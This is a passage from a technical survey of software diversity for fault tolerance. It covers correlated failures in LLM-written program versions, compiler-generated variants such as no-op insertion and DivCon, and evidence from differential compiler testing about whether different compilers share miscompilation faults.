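If three programs each fail one of 30 tests, none of them is correct, so *A* is 0. Under independence, *m* is 0.9967 and *I* is about 0.91. The vote passes every test unless two programs fail the same one. For ten such sets, we would expect about 9.1 correct votes under independence. If only four are correct, the effectiveness is 4/9.1, or 0.44.

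The measured value was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. The share of fully correct results rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 and 0.91. The choice of model mattered most:

| What the three versions had in common or varied | Effectiveness if the same | Effectiveness if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

With five versions from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.24. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unusual solution. Changing the problem itself may work better. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a form of cross-checking that rearranges which errors can match. It proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that this gives more confidence than picking the most common answer.

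Manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs showed why so many failures coincided. In one problem, many programs looped up to the largest input value instead of using a short formula, and all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault. In another problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of judging a grid by its overall dimensions and ignoring its layout. Nogueira and colleagues consider such diversity an illusion, but it is still useful to a voter as long as the versions fail on different inputs.

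The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions. But high effectiveness does not mean high reliability. No combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which gave a correct result 98 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for sets drawn from the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini.

### Pairing AI-written and human-written programs

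A larger difference between developers might reduce the overlap. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared programs by 14 models with thousands of contest entries that people wrote before such models existed. They studied pairs of programs, counting a pair as failed only when both programs failed. To compare programs of equal quality, they discarded the worst ones until the average failure rate fell to a chosen level. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program.

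| Problem and failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best in both cases, and in some groups they failed together less often than independent programs would. But large improvements are easy to get when most programs in a group are perfect. In the earlier example with a difficulty of 0.01 on 1 per cent of inputs, a pair was a hundred times less likely to fail than one program, and that holds even if all the faulty programs fail identically.

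The models' advantage on 3n+1 may also depend on a single oversight by the human programmers. The task is to find the longest sequence that a certain rule produces from any starting number between two given integers. On each of 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43 per cent of the human programs failed. The commercial models' programs failed on these tests only 2.5 per cent of the time. The test ranges contain exactly 3,725 cases in which the first integer is larger than the second, so many people had probably assumed that the smaller one comes first. The models' programs may well have avoided this mistake because people have discussed the problem online for years. On a third problem, Factors and Factorials, the models' programs failed far more often than the human ones, apparently because of exact formatting requirements.

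Language diversity helped much more here than in the other two experiments. On 3n+1, pairing AI-written C++ and Java programs brought a 44,000-fold improvement at a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 4,800-fold for AI programs paired regardless of language. These groups contained few faulty programs, and the remaining C++ faults happened to affect different inputs from the Java ones. Changing the language can avoid faults that depend on it, such as integer overflow, which doesn't occur with ordinary Python integers, but it can't correct errors like choosing the wrong circle.

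### Looking for disagreement instead of voting

Inexpensive versions are more useful when a disagreement can stop the system or send a developer to look for the fault. In the Launch Interceptor data, 44 per cent of the individual versions failed at least once. Only 154 of the 1,128 possible pairs (14 per cent) ever failed together, so the other 86 per cent would have been safe if they stopped on disagreement.

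Two versions from the same model are a poor choice for N-version programming. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, asked each of two small models for six programs per problem and examined the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five programs gave identical wrong results in 31 per cent of these problems for one model and 49 per cent for the other. When each model supplied three of the six programs, the figure fell to 6 per cent. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, found that picking a program because it resembles the others favours common wrong programs, a problem they call the "popularity trap".

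Disagreements between versions can also expose gaps in a specification. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one developer used AI to build five implementations of a drawing application in about 120 hours. In two of them, turning a colour's saturation down to zero and up again changed green to red, because the programs discarded the hue when the colour became grey. The others kept the hue, and the specification did not define which behaviour was correct. The second implementation exposed most such gaps, the third exposed some subtler ones, and later ones exposed few more. The implementations shared a detailed specification and the design of the program that interpreted it, so they were not separate versions in the classical sense.

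*RENESIS* (2026), a paper on circuit design software, argues that the classical objection about correlated errors does not apply to its two implementations, because there is no vote and any difference between them stops the work. This is only partly right, because although correlated errors cannot outvote a correct program, a wrong answer still passes if both implementations give it. The project therefore also checks its circuits by simulation.

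### How far the results extend

The repeated Launch Interceptor experiment used capable agents but only one specification, and each configuration produced only one program, so another run could have produced a different dominant fault, or none. Nogueira and colleagues covered far more problems, but mostly with smaller or older models. They also excluded problems that most programs solved or that most failed, so their reliability figures do not describe ordinary programming. They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because the specifications are unambiguous, but ambiguity may also make failures more independent. In the reactor protection experiment, teams often filled gaps in their specification differently and so made different mistakes.

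Better models may make fewer mistakes but still make the same ones. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but repeated attempts by one model still failed together. Newer models also miss many of the same bugs when they check code. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs found in nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with those found by other models. Another model found 87 per cent of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5 per cent of those that all nine had missed. A project that uses AI models both to write and to check its versions may therefore miss the same faults at both stages.

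As single programs improve, a second version also has fewer errors to correct. Shafique (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had AI agents rewrite ten standard Linux utilities and tested them with random inputs. The new programs were typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, which suggests that an old utility and its AI-written replacement might make a better pair than two replacements.

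## How compilers produce different variants of one program

A compiler can produce variants from source code that a project already has, and their instructions, registers and memory addresses can all differ. A project has to test a newly written version as a new program, even if an AI wrote it.

### One function, three translations

The C function below is a slightly changed version of one in *Constraint-Based Software Diversification for Efficient Mitigation of Code-Reuse Attacks* (2020) by Tsoupidi, Castañeda Lozano and Baudry. It multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, so it returns 24 when *n* is 4.

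```
int factorial(int n) {
    int f = 1;
    while (n > 0) {
        f = f * n;
        n = n - 1;
    }
    return f;
}
```

A compiler could translate it into any of the following three fragments. They use a simplified notation for a processor with numbered registers, each of which holds one number. The calling code puts *n* in register r4 and reads the result from r2.

Variant A:

```
        r2 ← 1
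        if r4 ≤ 0, go to done
loop:   r2 ← r2 × r4
        r8 ← 1 if r4 < 2, otherwise 0
        r4 ← r4 − 1
        if r8 = 0, go to loop
done:   return
```

Variant B:

```
        r2 ← 1
        if r4 ≤ 0, go to done
loop:   r9 ← 1 if r4 < 2, otherwise 0
        r2 ← r2 × r4
        do nothing
        r4 ← r4 − 1
        if r9 = 0, go to loop
done:   return
```

Variant C:

```
        r3 ← r4
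        r2 ← 1
        if r3 ≤ 0, go to done
loop:   r2 ← r2 × r3
        r3 ← r3 − 1
        if r3 > 0, go to loop
done:   return
```

Variant B compares before it multiplies, keeps its result in r9 instead of r8, and contains an extra instruction that does nothing. Variant C works on a copy of *n* in r3. It needs no separate comparison because it tests *n* after the subtraction.

All three variants must take *n* from r4 and leave the result in r2, because the calling code relies on those registers. The subtraction must come after the multiplication, which uses the old value of *n*. In variant A's loop, these dependencies leave only two possible orders. If ten registers are free to hold the result of the comparison, the two orders and ten registers allow 20 different loops.

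Similar choices arise at every stage of compilation:

| Stage | Equivalent choices for this function | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation passes | Do two multiplications per jump; copy the function into the code that calls it; replace `factorial(5)` with 120 | The result must stay the same |
| Instruction selection | Compare *n* with 2 before the subtraction, or with 0 after it | The loop must run the same number of times |
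| Scheduling | Multiply first or compare first | Both need the old value of *n* |
| Register allocation | Keep the comparison in any free register | Callers expect *n* and the result in fixed places |
| Stack layout | Put *n* before or after *f* in memory, with or without a gap | The two must not overlap |
| Function order | Place `factorial` before or after other functions | Every call must go to the new address |
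| Linking | Combine the compiled files and libraries in a different order | Every reference between them must still match |

The stack is the memory where a function keeps local variables that are not in registers. An optimising compiler would keep both of this function's variables in registers, so the stack layout matters only if optimisation is off or registers run out. Function order offers far more choices, since even ten functions can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014), in *SoK*, a survey of automated diversity, explain that the linker is the practical place to reorder functions, because a compiler typically processes one source file at a time.

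### Diverse compiling

Diverse compiling uses these choices without special tools. The developer builds the same source program with different compilers, for different processors or with different settings. How much compiler code two variants share depends on what the developer changes.

| What differs | Compiler code behind both variants | Compiler code behind only one |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler, such as GCC and Clang | Little or none | Parser, optimiser and back end |
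| The back end, for one processor | Parser and most of the optimiser | Instruction selection, scheduling and register allocation |
| The processor, with one compiler | Parser, most of the optimiser and the general parts of the back end | The parts written for each processor |
| The settings, with one compiler | Parser and every pass that both settings use | Passes that only one setting switches on |

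Two compilers with different names may have much in common. Clang is part of LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler components, and the current C compilers from Intel and Arm are also based on LLVM. Even GCC and Clang often link programs with the same C library and start-up files, so both variants contain identical machine code that neither compiler produced during the build.

Conversely, two optimisation levels may run dozens of different passes on a large program and still produce identical code for a short function. The developer has to inspect the executables to find out whether different settings produced different code.

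Different compilers can translate the same few lines of arithmetic differently. For a speech recognition program on 32-bit Intel-compatible processors, GCC used an older family of floating-point instructions and LLVM used a newer one. In *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015) found that GCC's choice made one heavily used loop shorter. The two families differ in precision, which can make correct variants disagree, so a system that compares outputs exactly would have to give up this source of diversity.

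Diverse compiling requires little more than an extra build and works with commercial compilers that users cannot modify. But it yields only as many variants as there are suitable compilers, processors and settings. A developer who needs more than a few variants, or wants to control how they differ, needs a compiler designed to generate them.

### A different copy for every user

In 1993 Fred Cohen proposed protecting operating systems through what he called program evolution. A tool would replace instructions with equivalent ones, reorder them and add useless ones, so that each copy was different. Cohen's aim was to make an attack take more effort than it was worth. Four years later, Stephanie Forrest's group built a practical version that randomised the stack layout.

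*E unibus pluram* (Franz, 2010) extended the idea to a unique copy of every program for every user. An ordinary compiler always picks the same one of several equivalent translations, the one that looks fastest. Franz's "multicompiler" would pick at random for each download. An online store could run it with no extra work for the programmer or the user. Franz argued that downloads had removed the need to copy one master disc, and that rented computers had made the extra compilation affordable. Many of the alternatives run equally fast, and Franz expected a slowdown of at most about 5 per cent.

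Building the copies has become cheaper. Franz calculated 9 cents for one copy of the Firefox browser, based on a half-hour build on a server rented for about 18 cents an hour. At April 2013 prices, Homescu and colleagues could build a million copies for $7,020, or 0.7 cents each. Most of the saving came from renting spare server capacity at 1.8 cents an hour, since the build time had fallen only to 23 minutes. Storing the million copies would have cost another $103 a day.

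Their compiler parsed and optimised the source code once, stored the internal form, and repeated only the back end for each variant, which cut compilation time by 60 per cent. Larsen and colleagues report that such caching can save up to 92 per cent. The drawback for fault tolerance is that if an optimisation pass introduces an error before the compiler stores the internal form, every variant contains that error. Starting each build from the source code would not help if every build used the same passes with the same settings.

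### Instructions that do nothing

The simplest random change is to insert no-operation instructions, which take up space but don't affect the calculation. Homescu, Neisius and colleagues (2013), in *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity*, added this to LLVM. Before each machine instruction, their compiler has a chosen probability of inserting a no-operation instruction, which it picks at random from a set of five. Everything after the insertion moves to a higher address.

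The five instructions don't change the processor's flags, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. This matters because a later conditional jump may depend on the flags. One of the five instructions copies a register to itself. Adding zero to a register would also keep its value the same, but on Intel-compatible processors it changes the flags.

The compiler inserts them after optimisation, just before it emits machine code. By then, most operations correspond to exactly one machine instruction. If the compiler inserted useless code earlier, a later pass might remove that code.

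Randomising compilers can also substitute instructions, for example by replacing *a* + *b* with *a* − (−*b*), provided that no later instruction reads a flag that the two forms set differently. They can reorder instructions that do not depend on each other's results. Reordering usually has little effect on speed, but random reordering slowed a video compression program by 9 per cent in Homescu and colleagues' 2015 tests, because the speed of one tight loop depended on a well-chosen order.

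No-operation instructions cost most in code that runs often. To reduce this, the developer first builds a copy of the program that counts how many times each block of code runs, and tries it on typical inputs. The compiler then uses the counts to insert fewer instructions in busy blocks. If a block ran *x* times and the busiest block *x*_max times, the probability of an insertion before each instruction in that block is

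*p*(*x*) = *p*_max − (*p*_max − *p*_min) × log(1 + *x*) / log(1 + *x*_max).

A block that never ran gets the highest probability and the busiest block gets the lowest. The formula uses logarithms because the counts vary so widely. In one test program, the median block ran 117,635 times and the busiest about 2 billion times. If probabilities range from 10 to 50 per cent, the formula gives the median block about 28 per cent. Without the logarithms, that block and nearly all the others would get almost 50 per cent.

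On a standard set of test programs, the average slowdowns were:

| Probability of an insertion before each instruction | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| 50% everywhere | About 8% |
| 30% everywhere | Just under 5% |
| 10–50%, depending on the counts | 2.5% |
| 0–30%, depending on the counts | 1% |

The speech recognition program slowed by 25 per cent with insertions at 50 per cent everywhere, one of the largest slowdowns. Using the counts reduced this to 5 per cent with the 10–50 range and 1 per cent with the 0–30 range. These figures depend on the test inputs resembling real use, since a program that spends its time in different code would run more of the added instructions. They also vary with the computer and the choice of programs. With insertions at 50 per cent everywhere, the 2015 study measured an average slowdown of 5 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent in the 2013 study.

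### Searching for variants that are different and fast

DivCon, a tool built by Tsoupidi and colleagues, sets a limit on the slowdown before it looks for variants, whereas with a randomising compiler the developer measures the slowdown after the compiler has made its choices. DivCon treats the back end's work as a constraint problem, a set of unknowns with rules that any solution must obey. For each instruction, the unknowns are the processor cycle in which it starts, the machine instruction that carries it out, and the registers it uses. The rules come from the meaning of the program and the limits of the processor.

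Every solution is a correct translation, and a cost formula estimates how fast it runs. Let *o* be the cost of the best solution known. The user chooses a permitted loss of speed *p* and a minimum distance *h* between variants. DivCon then looks for a set of solutions in which

- every solution *s* has cost(*s*) ≤ (1 + *p*) × *o*, and
- every pair of solutions has distance(*s*₁, *s*₂) ≥ *h*.

DivCon starts from the best solution, discards about 70 per cent of the choices in it at random, and replaces them with random values that obey the rules. If the result is fast enough and different enough from all the earlier variants, DivCon keeps it and repeats the process from there. This method gave more varied results than plain random search.

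Tsoupidi and colleagues tested DivCon on 17 functions of 10 to 30 instructions each, for a processor type common in small devices. When allowed a loss of 10 per cent, it found 200 variants of each of 16 functions, in less than five seconds per function. The remaining function had only 26 possible variants because each of its instructions depended on another.

With no loss of speed allowed, DivCon still found 200 equally fast variants for nine of the functions, although it found fewer than ten for some others. With a 5 per cent loss allowed, it found 200 for all but the most constrained function. Speed and diversity therefore conflict less than the slowdown from inserted instructions suggests, at least where a function contains several independent calculations. However, the speeds are estimates from DivCon's model of the processor, and the functions were very short, so the method may be slower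 on the large functions in real programs.

### What every variant must preserve

A variant is correct if it does what the source language requires for every input on which the language defines the program's behaviour. Its behaviour on other inputs does not affect its correctness. For example, the factorial of 13 is 6,227,020,800, which is too large for a 32-bit signed integer, and C does not define what a program does when such an overflow occurs. One correct variant might keep the lowest 32 bits and return 1,932,053,504, while another might check for overflow and stop.

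Sometimes the language permits a program to have several results. C, for example, does not specify the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function call. If two arguments each read the next number from a file, programs built by two correct compilers may read them in opposite orders and so swap the numbers. A system that compares variants therefore needs correct compilers and source code with only one permitted result.

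According to Larsen and colleagues, automatic diversity is limited to changes that can be proved to preserve the program's behaviour. A compiler generally cannot substitute a different algorithm, because it has no high-level information about what the program is for. Tools that change finished executables without the source code also cannot always distinguish instructions from data. Larsen and colleagues warn that the two fastest of these tools may change what a program does.

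Franz proposed checking a randomising compiler by running many of its variants and comparing them with the output of an ordinary compiler. Such tests can find mistakes but cannot rule them out. A SAT solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can rule them out for a short sequence of instructions. The formula states that two sequences receive the same input but produce different results. If no such input exists, the sequences are equivalent.

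For example, dividing by 2 and shifting all the bits one place to the right give the same result for every non-negative integer. But in C, −1 divided by 2 is 0, and the shift gives −1. Tests with positive numbers would miss the difference, but a solver would find it. Superdiversifier, a tool from 2008, generates random instruction sequences, rejects most of them with quick tests and gives the rest to a solver.

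Whole programs are too large for this method. CompCert, a C compiler, instead has a computer-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the defined behaviour of every program. For register allocation, CompCert uses an unproved component to choose the registers and then runs a proved checker on the result. This approach would also suit a randomising compiler, because the random choices need no proof if a proved checker examines each result.

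Franz thought that testing one representative variant should be enough, because compilers had become so reliable that they almost never caused software errors. This is reasonable for a browser, whose source code is likely to contain many more faults than the compiler adds. It is less convincing for a system that uses variants to protect against miscompilation. Each random seed can produce an untested combination of compiler choices, so testing one variant reveals little about a compiler fault that affects only another.

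### Rebuilding a variant from its seed

If every user has a different executable, developers need a way to recreate any one of them. A randomising compiler makes its choices using a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the seed. Franz proposes giving each user the seed and an identifier for the source program along with the executable. To prepare an update, the store would use that seed to compile both the old and the new source, compare the results and send only the differences.

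To rebuild the same variant, developers have to keep the seed, the exact source code, the compiler and its settings, and the libraries. They must also remove accidental differences between builds, such as dates that the build inserts into the executable, or a link order that depends on which files finish compiling first.

How the compiler draws its random numbers affects how much of the executable changes after a small correction. If it uses one sequence for the whole program, an instruction added near the beginning shifts every later draw and changes almost the entire executable. Starting a new sequence for each function, from the seed and the function's name, keeps the changes local.

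Crash reports pose a similar problem. A report typically contains the address of the instruction that failed, and developers use a table from the build to find the corresponding line of source code. With a million variants, the same fault appears at a million different addresses. Larsen and colleagues point out that keeping a table for each variant would take too much space, so they suggest converting each report to the form that the ordinary executable would have produced. Developers can use the seed to rebuild the variant and work out the conversion. Anyone else with the seed can rebuild it too, so a system that relies on variants for security has to keep seeds secret.

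### Using variants to find faults

Developers can also use variants for back-to-back testing before a program goes into service, as the reactor protection experiment did with separately written programs. In 2013 Stephen Crane, a member of the Irvine group that developed the randomising compiler, proposed adding random code generation to LLVM and suggested that random scheduling could also help test compilers and processors.

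A reproducible seed helps developers find out why a variant fails. Suppose a variant with 1,000 random changes gives a wrong answer and the ordinary executable does not. The developer can rebuild the variant with half the changes, see whether it still fails, and continue with the half that causes the failure. If a single change triggers the failure, about ten builds are enough to find it. That change may be harmless and have only exposed a mistake in the source code, such as a variable that the program never sets.

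### Differences in code and differences in failures

The number of instructions that differ between two variants depends on how one counts them, and DivCon can use either of two measures. Hamming distance counts the instructions that start in a different processor cycle, while Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Two of DivCon's translations of the factorial function differ in their instruction order by one added no-operation instruction. Their Levenshtein distance is 1, but their Hamming distance is 3 because the added instruction delays others. Tsoupidi and colleagues call Levenshtein distance more accurate but used Hamming distance for most of their tests because it was much faster to calculate.

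Neither measure depends on which registers a variant uses. If variants A and B differed only in that A used r8 and B used r9, both distances would be zero. But if r8 were broken and always held 0, variant A would never leave its loop, while variant B would work normally. Variants A and C, however, differ in many instructions but would give the same wrong answer if the source code started *f* at 0 instead of 1. The distance between two variants therefore cannot replace the probability that they fail together.

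Adding more no-operation instructions can make variants more alike and their addresses easier to predict. Homescu and colleagues use five such instructions; one is one byte long and the other four are two bytes long. If the compiler inserts one before half of the program's instructions, the address of the thousandth instruction moves by 900 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of about 30. If it inserts one before every instruction, the average rises to 1,800 bytes but the standard deviation falls to about 13, because the only remaining choice is which instruction to insert.

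Security researchers often measure diversity by entropy, which reflects how many variants are possible and how evenly the compiler chooses among them. Homescu and colleagues showed why this can mislead. Suppose an attack jumps to a useful piece of code at a known address. If the compiler inserts no-operation instructions at that address, directly before the useful code, the processor runs through them to the useful code and the attack still works. The compiler could create any number of variants this way, all vulnerable to the same attack.

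They therefore counted gadgets, short pieces of existing code that an attacker can chain together, and checked how many remained usable at the same address. In the 2013 tests, with the fastest setting, 0.05 per cent of gadgets survived in the largest program and 18 per cent in the smallest. Much of the smallest program was C library code that the compiler had not varied. The surviving gadgets were concentrated in that code, which an average over the whole executable would not have shown.

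Counting surviving gadgets is useful because one kind of attack needs them. Other causes of failure need other measures. For a miscompilation, it matters whether both variants went through the faulty part of the compiler. For a broken circuit, it matters whether both use that circuit at the same point in the calculation. For an unset variable, it matters whether both find the same leftover value in memory. A change that helps with one of these may do nothing for the others. Combining changes can even do harm. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of techniques that resist attack separately but become vulnerable when combined in a system that runs variants side by side.

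## Compiler faults: whether different compilers fail on the same program

Variants from two compilers protect against a miscompilation only if the compilers do not mistranslate the same program in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from compiler testers, who usually look for miscompilations by giving several compilers the same program and comparing the results. These comparisons also show whether different compilers fail on the same program.

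### Testing compilers against each other

A tester who feeds a compiler random programs has no list of right answers. Differential testing avoids the need for one. If several compilers translate the same program and the executables print different results, at least one compiler is wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used this method with Csmith, a program generator built in John Regehr's group at the University of Utah. A test runs as follows:

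1. Csmith writes a random C program, which may be thousands of lines long. The program needs no input, and it ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables.
2. Several compilers translate the program, usually at several optimisation levels.
3. The tester runs all the executables and compares the checksums. With three or more compilers, a vote suggests which one is wrong.
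4. Someone cuts the program down to a few lines that still go wrong, and checks by hand what the correct result is.

The method works only if each program has a single correct result. The program must avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, and its result must not depend on 52 other kinds where the compiler may choose among several options. To ensure this, Csmith gives every variable a starting value, tracks where each pointer can point, and wraps arithmetic in checks that prevent overflow.

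The group reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC and LLVM accounted for 281 of the bugs. In 186 of these the compiler crashed, which a developer would notice at once, and the other 95 were miscompilations.

### Why two compilers rarely give the same wrong answer

Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers produce the same wrong result, or even two unrelated compilers do so. They contrast this with the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs are in the passes that rearrange the program's internal form, which differs from compiler to compiler.

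One of the LLVM bugs is an example of such a mistake. The condition "*x* equals *a*, or *x* is less than *b*" can be shortened to "*x* is less than *b*" if the constant *a* is less than *b*. LLVM checked this before shortening the condition, but it compared the two constants as unsigned numbers. With *a* = 0 and *b* = −3, it treated −3 as 4,294,967,293, so the check passed. The shortened condition was then false for *x* = 0, where the original was true. The C standard does not mention this shortcut, so another compiler would fail on this program in the same way only if its developers invented the shortcut too, wrote their own check and made the same mistake in it. Knight and Leveson's students, by contrast, all worked directly from one specification and mishandled the same special cases in it.

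The table shows where in the two compilers the bugs were, counting both crashes and miscompilations.

| Part of the compiler | GCC bugs | LLVM bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Front end, which reads the source code | 0 | 10 |
| Optimiser | 49 | 75 |
| Back end | 17 | 74 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 |

Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, provide some support for this explanation. They had a language model turn code from real projects into self-contained functions, then joined these functions through calls and shared variables. The functions exposed compiler bugs only when combined into programs with many dependencies, which give an optimiser more to analyse and more chances to make mistakes.

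### How strong the evidence is

The absence of shared wrong answers does not prove that compilers fail independently. In one experiment Yang and colleagues put a million random programs through 11 releases of GCC and 10 of LLVM. The median GCC release miscompiled about 0.015 per cent of the programs, and the median LLVM release about 0.18 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would fail on

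1,000,000 × 0.00015 × 0.0018 = 0.27 programs.

So even a tenfold excess, like the one Knight and Leveson measured, would have produced only about three coincident failures in a million programs. Three years of testing gave many more opportunities to see such failures than this experiment did, but testers could still have missed a moderate dependence between compilers.

Two compilers can also fail on the same program but give different answers. The worst LLVM release miscompiled 7.5 per cent of the programs, so by chance alone it would have failed on about 11 of the same programs as the median GCC release. Unrelated mistakes almost always produce different checksums, though, so comparing the checksums would still reveal the failures. The tests therefore support Avizienis's second conjecture, that wrong answers will differ, more directly than they support independence. Different wrong answers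 are enough for a system that stops when its variants disagree, as long as its output is more than a yes or no.

### Where compilers may share faults

Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or functions that take a varying number of arguments. Two teams of compiler writers are most likely to misread the standard in the same way where its rules are intricate and few programs depend on them, and the tests left out some of those areas.

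*RVISmith* (2025) describes tests of the functions through which C programs use the vector instructions of RISC-V processors. Some of these functions let the programmer choose how to round floating-point results, and both GCC and LLVM mishandled this. GCC failed to restore the previous rounding mode afterwards, so later calculations were wrong. LLVM generated an instruction that tried to set an illegal mode, which crashed the program. Because the two faults had different effects, a system comparing the two variants would have detected either one.

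Another recurring mistake is confusing signed and unsigned numbers. It caused the LLVM bug above and appears to explain why a release of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux treated 1 as greater than 255 when the two numbers had different types. CompCert, the compiler with a computer-checked proof, had a similar bug. The three teams made the same kind of mistake in different parts of their compilers, and different programs triggered it.

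Comparing compilers cannot reveal an error that they all make. Yang and colleagues give a borderline case. Dividing the most negative integer by −1 gives a result too large for the integer type, but the remainder is 0. The 1999 C standard did not list taking this remainder as undefined, yet most compilers treated it as undefined, and a later edition of the standard made it so. When every compiler deviates from the standard, it may be hard to say whether the compilers or the standard is at fault.

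Shared code is a more practical concern. Several C++ compilers use the Edison Design Group's front end and would inherit any fault in it. Alibaba's XuanTie compiler is based on GCC and LLVM. *RVISmith* lists four groups of vector functions on which XuanTie failed, and GCC failed on three of them with the same symptoms.

Compilers for different languages can also share code. Clang and the standard Rust compiler both use LLVM to optimise programs and generate machine code. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, counted 124 miscompilations that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026 and that could plausibly affect Rust. The bug reports described them in LLVM's internal form, so the researchers had a language model look for Rust programs that would trigger them. It found such programs for 60 of the 124 bugs, but Rust programs may be able to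 trigger more. A project that writes one version in C and another in Rust may therefore use the same optimiser and back end for both.

Changing the processor removes some of these faults. Tan and colleagues collected 88 miscompilations of Rust programs, the 60 from LLVM and 28 more from reports about the Rust compiler. They recompiled the programs for two virtual machines that execute RISC-V code. On one, 48 still produced a wrong output, and on the other, 46 did. Most of the rest disappeared because the compiler never reached the faulty code when compiling for those machines, for example because that code handled instructions the machines lack. Variants that one compiler produces for two processors can therefore still share many of its faults.

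### Why two settings protect less than two compilers

*Solsmith* (2025) distinguishes comparisons between different compilers, between optimisation levels of one compiler, and between releases of one compiler. A designer choosing variants needs to know how many faults each kind of comparison would expose.

Chen, Hu and colleagues, in *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques*, measured this in 2016 for the first two. They tested one release each of GCC and LLVM on random programs at five optimisation levels, from -O0, which switches optimisation off, to -O3. Intel's compiler decided which was wrong when GCC and LLVM disagreed. On the same set of programs, the two kinds of comparison exposed these numbers of bugs:

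| Compiler under test | Compared with other compilers | Compared with its own -O0 output |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | 18 | 18 |
| LLVM | 16 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 28 |

Comparing optimisation levels found no bugs that comparing compilers missed, and it missed six of LLVM's 16 bugs. When the two methods had equal computing time rather than the same programs, comparing optimisation levels found 31 bugs in 90 hours and comparing compilers found 26. The difference arose because comparing optimisation levels needed 5 compilations per program instead of 11. Testing more programs in the same time helps someone looking for compiler bugs, but not a running system, which executes only one program.

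Comparing optimisation levels misses bugs in code that every level uses. Ubuntu's GCC gave the wrong answer for 1 and 255 at every level, so comparing levels would not have revealed the bug. Yang and colleagues found nine miscompilations in LLVM and two in GCC that occurred with optimisation switched off.

Even the figure of 28 out of 34 is too favourable to a pair of settings, because Chen and colleagues compared -O0 with each of the other four levels. Unoptimised code is slow, so a real pair might use -O2 and -O3, which share most of their passes. One of the GCC bugs in *RVISmith* made a program skip half its data at both levels. Switching off individual optimisations can still leave two variants with the same fault. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025) reports test programs that failed at -O1 and still failed with every optimisation listed for that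 level disabled.

If a randomising compiler reruns only the back end for each variant, the variants share every fault in the earlier stages. In the Csmith results, those stages would account for about three-quarters of the classified GCC bugs and just over half of the LLVM bugs. The share may be lower in ordinary use, because Csmith's developers tuned it to strain the optimiser.

A compiler can also contain two code generators. The compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, has an older one that produces machine code directly and a newer one that first translates the program into an intermediate form. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (Shastry, 2026) compared the output of the two, and also compared optimised with unoptimised code. These comparisons found 25 miscompilations in just over three years, nearly two-thirds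 of them caused by optimisation. The two generators share a front end and a final stage, so a fault in either of those parts could affect both outputs equally.

Using two releases of one compiler is probably the weakest choice. A new release keeps most of the old code, including any unnoticed faults, and some of the Solidity bugs had gone unnoticed for years. In the *RVISmith* tests, many programs gave different results at -O0 and -O3 with both LLVM 17 and LLVM 18. The problem was gone in LLVM 19, so pairing 17 with 19 would have helped, but pairing 17 with 18 might not have.

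To protect against miscompilation, a designer with room for two variants should build them with compilers that have separate origins. Clang and Intel's current compiler are both based on LLVM, so in a vote among programs built with GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler, two of the three votes would depend on LLVM.

### How often a miscompilation matters

Using different compilers protects against miscompilation, which seldom affects a given program. Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Galápagos*, counted 340 unresolved miscompilation reports for Clang and 47 for GCC in July 2024. Most of these bugs appear only when a program contains unusual source code.

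Tan and colleagues tested how often ordinary programs contain such code. For every bug that occurred on one of their virtual machines, they built 13 programs from ten Rust projects twice, once with the faulty compiler and once with the same compiler after the fix. Of the 552 pairs that built, 447 were identical byte for byte, so the bug could not affect those programs on any input. In nine more pairs, only the layout differed. The other 96 pairs gave the same output on every input the researchers tried, although other inputs might reveal a difference.

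This makes the compiler's contribution to *c* small for most programs in the earlier calculation with shared failures *s* and peculiar failures *c*. The developer can get part of the benefit of a second compiler from back-to-back testing alone. Running both variants in service adds protection for untested inputs.

### Changing the source code instead of the compiler

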